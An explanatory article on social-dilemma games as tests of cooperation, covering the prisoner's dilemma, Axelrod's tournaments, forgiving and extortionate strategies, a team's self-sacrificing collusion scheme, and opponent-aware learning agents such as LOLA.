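# Social-dilemma games as tests of cooperation under adversarial interference

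## Social dilemmas as tests of cooperation

A social dilemma is a situation where each agent does better by serving itself, but all do worse when everyone does so. The usual example is herders on a shared pasture. Each herder gets all the income from an extra cow but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so they all add cows until the pasture fails. Economists, biologists and philosophers have long studied such situations through very small games. Computer scientists now use the same games to test artificial agents. They want to know whether agents that pursue their own reward come to cooperate, whether payments between agents help, and how much harm one agent can do when it exploits the others or tries to make them fail.

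The prisoner's dilemma is the best known of these games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form one hundred times in a row in early 1950. They wanted to see whether the players would settle on the outcome that theory predicts, and the players did not. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which two accomplices in separate cells must each decide whether to confess.

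### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5). R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

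If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection gives a higher payoff in both cases, so it "strictly dominates" cooperation, and a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see this. The same is true for the column player, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own move.

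Researchers who repeat the game usually add a second condition, 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. These payoffs meet the condition, since 6 > 5. Cooperating every round gives each player 3 per round, while taking turns gives an average of 2.5, so steady cooperation is still the best the pair can do.

Players have two reasons to defect in this matrix. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call them greed (T > R, a gain of 2 from exploiting a cooperator) and fear (P > S, a loss of 1 avoided when the other defects). Other dilemmas give players only one of these reasons, such as greed in Chicken or fear in Stag Hunt. The distinction matters for remedies because a guarantee that compensates an exploited cooperator removes the fear but not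 the greed.

### Why repetition can change the answer

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, so a player who defects can be punished later. The threat of punishment matters more when further rounds are more likely. Let δ be the probability that another round follows each round, and suppose that the partner cooperates until it first meets a defection and then always defects. A player who always cooperates gets 3 each round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is one half or more. At δ = 0.9, the expected totals are 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

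The threshold for the continuation probability is (T − R)/(T − P). Permanent defection is the harshest punishment available in this game, so below the threshold no threat can keep two selfish players cooperating in every round. The threshold depends on the payoffs, which differ from paper to paper. Leibo and colleagues use 4, 3, 1 and 0, which give a threshold of one third. A game that continues with probability 0.4 can therefore support steady cooperation with their payoffs but not with 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which the threshold is one half. When two papers seem to disagree, different payoffs may be the reason.

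Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect, so two players who always defect are in equilibrium however long the game lasts. In theory, a known final round also removes the reason to cooperate, because both players will defect in that round whatever happened before. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore gains them nothing later, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people mostly ignore this reasoning and play long games of fixed length much like open-ended ones, except near the end.

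Language models seem to follow the single-round logic closely. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas, and all of them defected throughout when the games included neither repetition nor any other support for cooperation.

### Agents that learn

Many of the players in this field are programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. An agent observes the state of the game and chooses an action. Its policy is its rule for choosing, usually a set of probabilities. In the IPD, a policy may hold one probability of cooperating for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The reward is the number the agent receives after acting. An episode is one complete play of the game, and the return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted.

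Policy-gradient learning adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher returns become more probable. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, give the update in its usual form:

new θ = θ + β · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) · Gₜ

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action taken at step t, given what the agent observed. The symbol ∇ gives the direction to move θ to make that action more probable, Gₜ is the return that followed, and β sets the step size. A return of 5 changes θ more than a return of 3, so over many episodes the policy comes to favor actions that are followed by higher returns.

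A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows where this leads. Let the learner cooperate with probability p and its partner with probability q. The learner's expected reward is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and its slope with respect to p is −(1 + q). The slope is negative for every value of q, so training lowers p whatever the partner does. Two such learners both drift to defection and end with 1 each. Neither made a mistake: each followed its own reward correctly.

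When an episode ends also matters, because a standard learner counts only the reward that arrives before then. Yang and colleagues point out that a gift to another agent changes that agent's behaviour only after many updates, usually several episodes later, so the giver may never benefit from it.

### Why researchers use games this small

The researcher knows the best possible outcome exactly. In the matrix above, a pair can earn at most 6 per round, and two selfish players in a single round earn 2, so a trained pair that averages 4 is halfway between the selfish outcome and the best one. But the payoffs are exact only because someone specified them, and that simplification removes much of what makes cooperation difficult elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues list features of real situations that a matrix leaves out: choices extend over time, cooperation belongs to a whole course of behaviour and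 comes in degrees, each side can often see what the other is starting to do, and everyone has only partial information.

An ordinary computer can run thousands of repeated games in seconds, while Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps to measure how they behaved in a simple two-dimensional world. Running a game many times makes it possible to tell a real effect from luck, but even a very precise result gives no information about other games.

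Small games also let researchers change one feature at a time. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes R at 1 and P at 0, then sets T = 1 + D_g and S = −D_r. Raising D_g increases only the temptation to defect, while raising D_r increases only the loss from being exploited. Researchers can vary the number of players in the same way. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), each agent plays one action against everyone in its neighbourhood and receives the average payoff. Because defection dominates in every pair, it also dominates in the group. Outside the laboratory, these features tend to change together, so an effect found by changing one alone may disappear when they all change.

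When cooperation collapses in a game with two actions and a few probabilities, a researcher can see which probability changed. But a cause found in the matrix may not be a cause in the situation it represents. Leibo and colleagues give good evidence of this from two games they designed. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of play. In Wolfpack, two hunters share a reward if both are near the prey when it is captured. When the researchers reduced each game to a table of payoffs for cooperative and defecting policies, both tables were prisoner's dilemmas. Someone who had studied only the tables would have made the same prediction for both games, but the same change in conditions promoted cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other.

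### Kinds of interference

Errors are the mildest kind of interference. An agent may try to cooperate but have its move carried out as a defection, which changes that round's payoffs from 3 and 3 to 5 and 0. Or it may cooperate while its partner is wrongly told that it defected. The payoffs then stay at 3 and 3, but the partner may still retaliate.

Success against random errors is weak evidence of safety against an opponent, who can choose where to strike. *Byzantine Game Theory* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle. Four boxes are labelled 8, 7, 5 and 4, but one is empty, and a player may open only one. If the empty box is chosen at random, the player should open the box labelled 8, for an expected payoff of 6. If an adversary who knows the player's rule chooses the empty box, that same choice yields nothing, and the player's best option is to randomise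 among the top three boxes, for an expected payoff of 4.27.

The payoff matrix itself describes exploitation, in which one player defects while the other keeps cooperating. The exploiter gets 5 per round and its partner gets 0. The exploiter wants the partner to keep playing and cooperating.

An agent may also refuse to take part. The optional prisoner's dilemma adds a third move, staying out, which gives both players a payoff between those for mutual defection (P) and mutual cooperation (R). If that payoff is 2, a player who expects the other to defect does better to stay out (2) than to defect (1) or cooperate (0), so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Refusal is then a defence against defection, but in a task that needs a minimum number of participants, such as the lever-and-door game Escape Room, it can also block everyone else.

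False incentives become possible once agents can pay one another. In the matrix above, a payment of more than 2 for each act of cooperation outweighs both the greed and the fear, so cooperation becomes the better move. In the scheme of Yang and colleagues, a learner adds the payments it receives to its reward from the game and trains on the total, which doesn't show whether a payment is sincere. A payer could in principle train a partner to cooperate, then stop paying and defect. The partner would keep cooperating without payment until further training changed its behavior.

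Sabotage means acting to lower others' rewards or to make a shared task fail, whether or not the saboteur gains by it. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) studies saboteurs in a network whose members can either pay for protection against a virus or risk infection. The saboteurs falsely claim to be protected, so a virus can spread through nodes that their neighbours believed were safe.

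### Selfish agents and hostile agents

Papers in this field often use "adversarial" for both selfish and hostile agents. A selfish agent maximises its own reward and is indifferent to what the others get. A hostile agent wants the others to lose, and will sacrifice some of its own reward if necessary. Both defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so an observer can't tell them apart. The selfish agent does so to raise its own payoff, and the hostile agent to lower its partner's, by 3 if the partner cooperates and by 4 if the partner defects.

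Selfish and hostile players behave differently when the game repeats. With δ at 0.9, the threat of retaliation is enough to keep a selfish player cooperating, and its partner can earn 3 per round. A hostile player defects regardless, so its partner can earn no more than 1. Moscibroda and colleagues use separate measures for the losses caused by selfishness and malice. The Price of Anarchy compares a selfish society with the best outcome that full collaboration could reach. The Price of Malice compares a selfish society that contains malicious players with one that contains none. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Taxes and payments can reduce the loss from selfishness, but they do little about the loss from malice because malicious players do not respond to them. In some cases, the presence of malicious players can even be beneficial. In the virus game, very cautious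 players who know that liars are present may buy more protection, which can leave the whole network better off than if everyone had been merely selfish.

Spite lies between the two. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer describe it as utility that an agent derives from others' losses. If an agent values its own payoff minus w times its partner's, and its partner answers the first defection by defecting forever, the agent will keep cooperating only if the probability of another round is at least (2 + 3w)/(4 + w). This threshold is the familiar one half for a purely selfish agent (w = 0) and about 0.78 at w = 0.5. At w = 1, the agent cares only about the difference between the two scores and will cooperate only if another round is certain.

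## Fixed strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

A fixed strategy is a complete rule for playing the repeated game, which the player keeps whatever the results. Always defecting is one such strategy. Another is to cooperate until the partner first defects and then defect for good, the threat that gives the threshold of one half. There are unlimited possible rules, and a good reply to one can be a poor reply to another. In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, organized a contest to compare some of these rules.

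### Axelrod's two tournaments

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes a tournament among fourteen computer programs, submitted at Axelrod's invitation by psychologists, economists, mathematicians, political scientists and a sociologist. Each program could use the whole history of its current game to choose a move. Axelrod added a program called RANDOM, which cooperated half of the time, and matched every program with every other and with a copy of itself. Each pair played five games of 200 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Partners who cooperated throughout got 600 points each per game, and partners who defected throughout got 200. The program with the highest average score over all its games would win, so there was no separate reward for outscoring a particular opponent.

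The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted the winner, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The program was four lines long, the shortest in the contest, and averaged 504 points. An entry by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500, and RANDOM came last with 276.

Axelrod calls a program "nice" if it is never the first to defect, though he overlooked defections in the last two rounds. Eight entries were nice, and they took the first eight places with averages from 472 to 504. The best of the others averaged 401. The nice programs all scored about 600 against one another, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other programs, mainly two that Axelrod calls kingmakers. The more important of these, Leslie Downing's program, estimated how its partner responded to its moves and chose the move that would score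 highest. It started by assuming that its partner would not respond at all, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat retaliated immediately and went back to cooperating as soon as Downing's program did, so Downing's program came to estimate that cooperating would earn it more points. Tit-for-tat scored 597 in that match. James Friedman's entry, which never cooperates again after a single defection, scored 207 against Downing's program.

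Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner, because it defects only in reply. It also never falls more than 5 points behind, the gap created by one unanswered defection. Some programs tried to improve on it. Johann Joss's entry, for example, played tit-for-tat but defected one time in ten after its partner had cooperated. In a game that Axelrod prints in full, two of these extra defections were enough to end cooperation by round 25. Joss's program beat tit-for-tat by 241 to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

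Axelrod also found programs that would have won if anyone had entered them. One was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. He had sent it to all the contestants as a sample, and it would have averaged 532. Another was a version of Downing's program with a more optimistic initial estimate of its partners, which would have averaged 542.

Axelrod's second tournament had 62 entries from six countries, and all the entrants had received his analysis of the first. Each game now ended after any given round with probability 0.00346, so nobody could plan a defection for the last round. Anyone could submit tit-for-tat, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and it won again. Tit-for-two-tats, entered by the biologist John Maynard Smith, came 24th. It did badly against programs like TESTER, which defects in the first round to check whether its partner retaliates. If the partner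 does, TESTER cooperates once and then plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it soon settles into defecting every other round. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it never retaliates against TESTER. Once this pattern sets in, TESTER averages 4 points per round and tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. But TESTER scored so poorly against other opponents that it finished 46th.

To test how much the result depended on the particular programs entered, Axelrod constructed six variants of the tournament with very different mixtures of programs. Tit-for-tat won five and came second in the sixth. He also simulated successive generations in which each program's share of the population grew in proportion to its score. Paul Harrington's entry, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about two hundred generations by exploiting weaker programs. It declined when those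 programs disappeared and was extinct by the thousandth generation.

### When tit-for-tat is an equilibrium

A tournament tests a strategy only against the programs entered in it. A more general test is to suppose that everyone plays tit-for-tat and check whether a single player could gain by doing something else. As before, let δ be the probability of another round. Tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move, so a deviator can do no better than to repeat a pattern of one or two moves. The two patterns to check are defecting every time and alternating between defection and cooperation.

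Tit-for-tat treats a player who always defects exactly as permanent retaliation does, so the threshold for that pattern is again one half. A player who alternates gets 5 for defecting, then 0 for cooperating while tit-for-tat retaliates, then 5 again, and so on:

5 + 0·δ + 5δ² + 0·δ³ + … = 5/(1 − δ²)

Alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat is worth 5/(1 − δ²), where δ is the probability of another round. This is no better than the 3/(1 − δ) from steady cooperation when 5 ≤ 3(1 + δ), so tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only when δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, cooperating is worth 7.5 and always defecting 6.5, but alternating is worth 7.8. Permanent retaliation would deter both kinds of defector at that value. Tit-for-tat doesn't deter the alternating kind because it resumes cooperating after a single cooperative move.

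For other payoffs, the threshold for tit-for-tat is the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With the payoffs Leibo and colleagues use (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), both ratios are one third, so permanent retaliation and tit-for-tat have the same threshold.

Always defecting is an equilibrium at every value of δ, but Axelrod argues that tit-for-tat could still get started if its players arrived in a cluster. At δ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players expect 30 points each from a game together. A tit-for-tat player expects 9 against a permanent defector, and two defectors expect 10 each. Tit-for-tat therefore does better than defection once more than 1 in 21 of its games, about 5 per cent, are with other tit-for-tat players. The argument assumes that the newcomers are a negligible part of the population but meet each other more often than they would by chance. A cluster of defectors can't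 invade tit-for-tat in the same way, because Axelrod proves that a nice strategy that can resist a single invader can also resist a group.

### One error between two tit-for-tat players

So far, each player has made the moves it intended and seen its partner's moves correctly. Suppose instead that two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating when A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
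|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | D (error) | C | D | C |
| **B** | C | C | D | C | D |

In round 3, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. They then swap moves every round, so each player's score alternates between 5 and 0, an average of 2.5. Both are following the rule correctly, and only another error can end the pattern.

The effect of the next error depends on which player makes it. If the player who was due to defect cooperates instead, steady cooperation returns. If the player who was due to cooperate defects instead, both players keep copying each other's defections until another error occurs. The two cases are equally likely. An error during steady cooperation or steady defection always leads back to alternation.

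The game therefore passes through phases, and every second phase is an alternation. All phases have the same average length, because any error by either player ends them. So over a long game the pair spends half of its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, and each player averages

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

The long-run average payoff does not depend on how often errors occur, because rarer errors make all the phases longer without changing the share of time spent in each. Even one error in a million moves therefore lowers the average from 3 to 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

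Errors have less time to do damage in a short game. Two tit-for-tat players with a 1 per cent chance of error on each move average about 2.46 points per round over 200 rounds. This helps to explain why tit-for-tat still came first, to Axelrod's surprise, when he reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misperceive each of its partner's moves. Tit-for-tat often got into long exchanges of retaliation, but a further misperception could end them, while less forgiving programs tended to stay stuck. Its first place shows only that it coped better than the other programs in that tournament.

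### Repairs and what can exploit them

An obvious fix is to forgive some defections. Tit-for-two-tats ignores any isolated defection, but the rule is predictable, so a program like TESTER can defect every other round without punishment. Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with some fixed probability g after a defection. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, a paper on experiments with extortion, lists generous tit-for-tat as the next champion after tit-for-tat, followed by win-stay, lose-shift.

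The two deviations used to test tit-for-tat also limit how generous a player can be. In a very long game, a permanent defector gets 5 whenever generous tit-for-tat forgives it and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g. This stays below 3 as long as g is less than one half. An alternating player gets 5 in the rounds when it defects and an average of 3g in the rounds when it cooperates, or (5 + 3g)/2 overall. That reaches 3 when g is one third, so one third is the limit. At this level, a single error leads on average to two further retaliations before one of the players forgives and cooperation resumes.

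A player using win-stay, lose-shift responds only to its own last payoff, repeating its move if it earned 5 or 3 and changing it if it earned 1 or 0. Suppose again that A defects by mistake, and that both players use this strategy. A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both return to cooperation two rounds after the error.

The next table compares the strategies' average payoffs per round in a very long game. When a strategy plays a copy of itself, the table gives the limit of that average as errors become rarer.

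| Strategy | Two copies with rare errors | Against a permanent defector | The defector's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

Any player can guarantee itself an average of at least 1 by always defecting. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift average less than that against a permanent defector because they continue to cooperate in some rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round, so the defector alternates between earning 5 and 1. The defector's average of 3 is the same as it would have earned by cooperating, so a hostile player can reduce its partner's average to 0.5 without lowering its own. If the game has any chance of ending, the defector earns slightly more than it would by cooperating, since the 5 comes first. With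 payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the defector averages only 2.5, and win-stay, lose-shift can be an equilibrium if δ is at least one half.

### Extortion

A permanent defector gives its partner no reason to cooperate. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computational biologist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described strategies that do give a reason, but take most of the benefit. They showed that a player that remembers only the previous round can unilaterally enforce a linear relationship of its choosing between the two players' average scores.

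Suppose an extortioner wants its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times its partner's:

(extortioner's average − 1) = 3 × (partner's average − 1)

For each possible outcome of the last round, the strategy subtracts three times its partner's surplus from its own and divides by 26, which is large enough to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1. If it cooperated in that round, its probability of cooperating again is 1 plus this number. If it defected, its probability of cooperating next is the number itself.

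| Last round (extortioner, partner) | Extortioner's surplus | Partner's surplus | Own surplus minus 3 × partner's | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method works because the extortioner's probability of cooperating can't rise or fall forever. Over a long game, the changes in it must average zero. Each change is the value in the fourth column divided by 26, so those values must also average zero. This means that the extortioner's average surplus is three times its partner's, whatever the partner does.

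If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner then averages 3.73 points a round, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, and the partner averages 1.91. If the partner always defects, both average 1. The extortioner's score always exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's, but the partner still scores highest by always cooperating. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, gives an example of extortion in which the scores are years in prison. The extortioner serves about 1.3 years and a partner who gives in serves about 3.1, while each serves 4 if both extort.

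Press and Dyson also found strategies that fix the partner's score. With the same payoffs, a player who cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 after the four results in the table holds its partner to an average of 2. A partner who always cooperates gets 3 in two thirds of the rounds and 0 in the rest, while one who always defects gets 5 in a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest. Both average 2, as does a partner using any other strategy, so the partner has no incentive to choose one strategy over another.

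Extortion works on a partner that adjusts its play only to improve its own score, which Press and Dyson call an evolutionary opponent. It does not work on tit-for-tat. In a long game, tit-for-tat always ends up with the same average score as its partner, and the only equal scores an extortioner's strategy allows are 1 point each per round. Tit-for-tat therefore avoids the unequal division but earns 0.91 less per round than a partner who accepts it. Some learning agents also develop extortion without anyone designing it.

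Evolutionary game theorists asked whether such strategies could spread through a population. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) concluded that zero-determinant strategies, the technical name for those that enforce a linear relation, are not evolutionarily stable and will evolve into less coercive ones. The example above suggests why. An extortioner gets 3.73 from an unconditional cooperator but only 1 from another extortioner, so as extortioners spread they lose the opponents they profit from, much as Harrington's program did. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms that live inside it, because extortioners then never have to play one another.

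The same mathematics allows a generous strategy, in which the player accepts the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. If its partner averages 2.5, for example, the player might average 2. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies of this kind resist replacement and can displace any non-cooperative strategy of the linear type, except in the smallest populations. A generous player scores lower than almost every opponent, but it does very well with other generous players, which matters more in a large population.

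People do not always refuse extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games between people and computer programs. When the games were long enough and the players knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged above the payoff for mutual cooperation. Knowing that the opponent is a machine may matter, since punishing a program that can't change its strategy achieves little.

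### Programs that sacrificed themselves

The 2012 work on instability also found an exception: strategies that enforce a linear relation can be stable, and can exploit others, if they can recognise one another. A team from the University of Southampton had already used recognition to win a 2004 tournament marking the anniversary of Axelrod's work. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reports that 223 programs took part and that competitors could submit more than one.

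Southampton submitted about sixty programs to an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Each began a game with a set sequence of roughly five to ten moves, and a partner that answered with the right sequence was almost certainly a teammate. One of the two then defected for the rest of the game, while the other sacrificed its own score by continuing to cooperate. The sacrificial programs defected against all outsiders, which kept the outsiders' scores down. Southampton's favoured programs took the first three places, while many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

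Sacrificing one program's score to raise a teammate's lowers the team's total, because a pair scores 5 points per round when one program exploits the other and 6 when both cooperate. But the tournament ranked programs individually. In a 200-round game where teammates use ten rounds to recognise each other, the favoured program gets 950 points from the remaining 190, compared with 570 if both cooperated. If it gets 5 points per round against teammates, who make up 27 per cent of its opponents, and only 2.5 against everyone else, it averages about 3.2. A program would average 3 if it and all its opponents always cooperated.

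Better retaliation would not have stopped the Southampton scheme. Tit-for-tat never loses to any opponent by more than 5 points, including the Southampton programs, but it still falls behind them in the ranking because of games between other programs. Limiting each competitor to one entry would have made the scheme harder to carry out, but separate competitors could still agree on a sequence of moves in advance.

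### How far the victory depended on the design

Axelrod offered his first report, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), as a "primer" on how to play the game well, and many later writers treated tit-for-tat as general advice. Rapoport and colleagues object that tit-for-tat's victory depended on the tournament's format, the measure of success and the payoffs.

To test the format, they took the scores from the first tournament and divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways. The best program in each group went through to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, 42.1 per cent of the time, but won only 11.0 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry won 30.0 per cent. A program by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport, which had originally come sixth, won 24.8 per cent. (Amnon Rapoport is the critique's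 first author. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat.)

These two programs gained their advantage by defecting at the end of the game. Each scored 600 points against tit-for-tat's 595, exactly the result of cooperating for 198 rounds and then defecting in the last two. In a final among nice programs, those 5 points were often decisive. The second tournament removed this advantage by making the last round unpredictable, and tit-for-tat won that tournament too. The regrouping is therefore good evidence that small changes in format can change the winner, but weaker evidence against tit-for-tat in games without a known end.

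Rapoport and colleagues then ranked the programs by the number of opponents they had outscored. Tit-for-tat came last with none, and the ranking had almost no relation to the ranking by points (a correlation of −0.10). In the 2004 tournament, the correlation was −0.45. Answering an earlier proposal of this kind, Axelrod noted that players who care only about relative scores are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because one player's gain is the other's loss and always defecting is the best strategy. Counting wins is therefore a poor test of cooperation, although it fairly describes what a spiteful opponent wants.

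Their objection to the kingmakers is harder to answer. If "effective" means doing well with a given partner, it should not depend on how other pairs score. But tit-for-tat came first largely because other nice programs scored poorly against Downing's entry, and a different opening assumption in that entry would have changed the winner.

Results also depend on the payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues cite experiments from 1965 in which people cooperated between 26.8 and 77.4 per cent of the time, depending on which of seven prisoner's dilemmas they played. The game with the least cooperation had payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit-for-tat might not win a tournament with even more extreme payoffs, and they cite simulations from 2011 in which different payoffs produced different winners. By the formula above, tit-for-tat is still an equilibrium in the 1965 game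 with the least cooperation, but only if the probability of another round is at least 49/51, or about 0.96.

The re-analysis supports niceness much more strongly than it supports tit-for-tat, since the eight nice programs won 99.7 per cent of the regrouped tournaments. However, that figure comes from a single set of opponents. Axelrod had proved that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every partner, and results from a far larger field have since supported him. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran a contest among all the strategies available to them, which they describe as the largest ever held. Tit-for-tat did not win, and the best entry from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. Almost all of the fifteen programs ahead of it had learned their strategies through reinforcement learning.

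## Learning agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

The trained programs that beat Axelrod's best entry had finished learning before the contest began. Cooperation is harder to reach when both players are still learning, because each player's partner keeps changing its strategy.

### Why independent learners usually defect

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in a repeated game with payoffs of 0 for exploiting a cooperator, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited. The discount factor δ was 0.96 per round. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is one of these policies, and with these payoffs it is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least one half. But in 50 runs, pairs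 of ordinary policy-gradient learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

A simplified version of the game shows why. With these payoffs, cooperating always costs a player 1 and always gives its partner 2. Suppose a player cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperates and with probability b after its partner defects. If the partner cooperates with probability q in every round, the slope of the partner's average reward with respect to q is

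−1 + 2δ(a − b) = −1 + 1.92(a − b)

The partner therefore gains by cooperating more only if a − b exceeds about 0.52. For tit-for-tat, a − b is 1. For a random starting policy, it is zero on average, so the partner usually learns to defect.

The player has no incentive to widen the difference between a and b, because ordinary policy-gradient learning treats the partner's policy as fixed. With q fixed, cooperating more often after either move reduces the player's reward, so training lowers both a and b. Reciprocity would raise the reward only later, by changing what the partner learns, and the update omits that effect. Two learners that started close to tit-for-tat would each get more reward by cooperating, so the outcome depends on the starting point.

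### LOLA: learning with the partner's next step in view

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule that includes the missing effect. They called it Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected returns, and θ₁ and θ₂ the numbers that determine their policies. Agent 1 updates its policy in three steps:

1. It predicts agent 2's next ordinary learning step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is the assumed size of that step.
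2. It estimates its own return after agent 2 has taken the step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step, this is roughly V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.
3. It changes θ₁ to increase that estimate, taking into account that Δθ₂ also depends on θ₁.

The result is

new θ₁ = θ₁ + β∇₁V₁ + βη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The β∇₁V₁ term is ordinary policy-gradient learning with step size β. In the next term, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in agent 2's policy would affect agent 1's return, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction of agent 2's learning. Together they move agent 1's policy towards behaviour that leads agent 2 to learn in ways that raise agent 1's return.

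In the simplified game, suppose a, b and q start at 0.5 and η is 0.5. Ordinary learning pushes a and b down, each with a slope of −0.48. The extra term adds 1.92 to the slope for a and subtracts 1.92 from the slope for b. The player therefore learns to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round in the full game, close to the −1 they would get from steady cooperation. When they estimated the slopes from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, they averaged −1.17. Most pairs learned something close to tit-for-tat. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers, since nobody had programmed the strategy in.

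The method needs a lot of information about the partner. In these experiments, each agent had access to the other's policy parameters and reward function. Foerster and colleagues also tried having agents infer the partner's policy from its moves in Coin Game, where two agents collect coloured coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. For agents that did this, about 60 per cent of the coins they collected were their own colour, compared with about 80 per cent for agents that had access to each other's parameters.

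### How the same power exploits a learner

A LOLA agent encourages its partner to cooperate because this raises its own reward, so it has no reason to share the benefit equally. In the simplified game, a player could cooperate 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. This difference in response is still enough to make an ordinary learner cooperate more. Once the learner always cooperates, the player averages −0.6 and the learner averages −1.8. The learner is only slightly better off than under mutual defection, as with the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson.

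LOLA exploited ordinary learners only mildly. When the two played each other, LOLA averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner averaged −1.54, which was still better than the −1.99 it would have earned with another ordinary learner.

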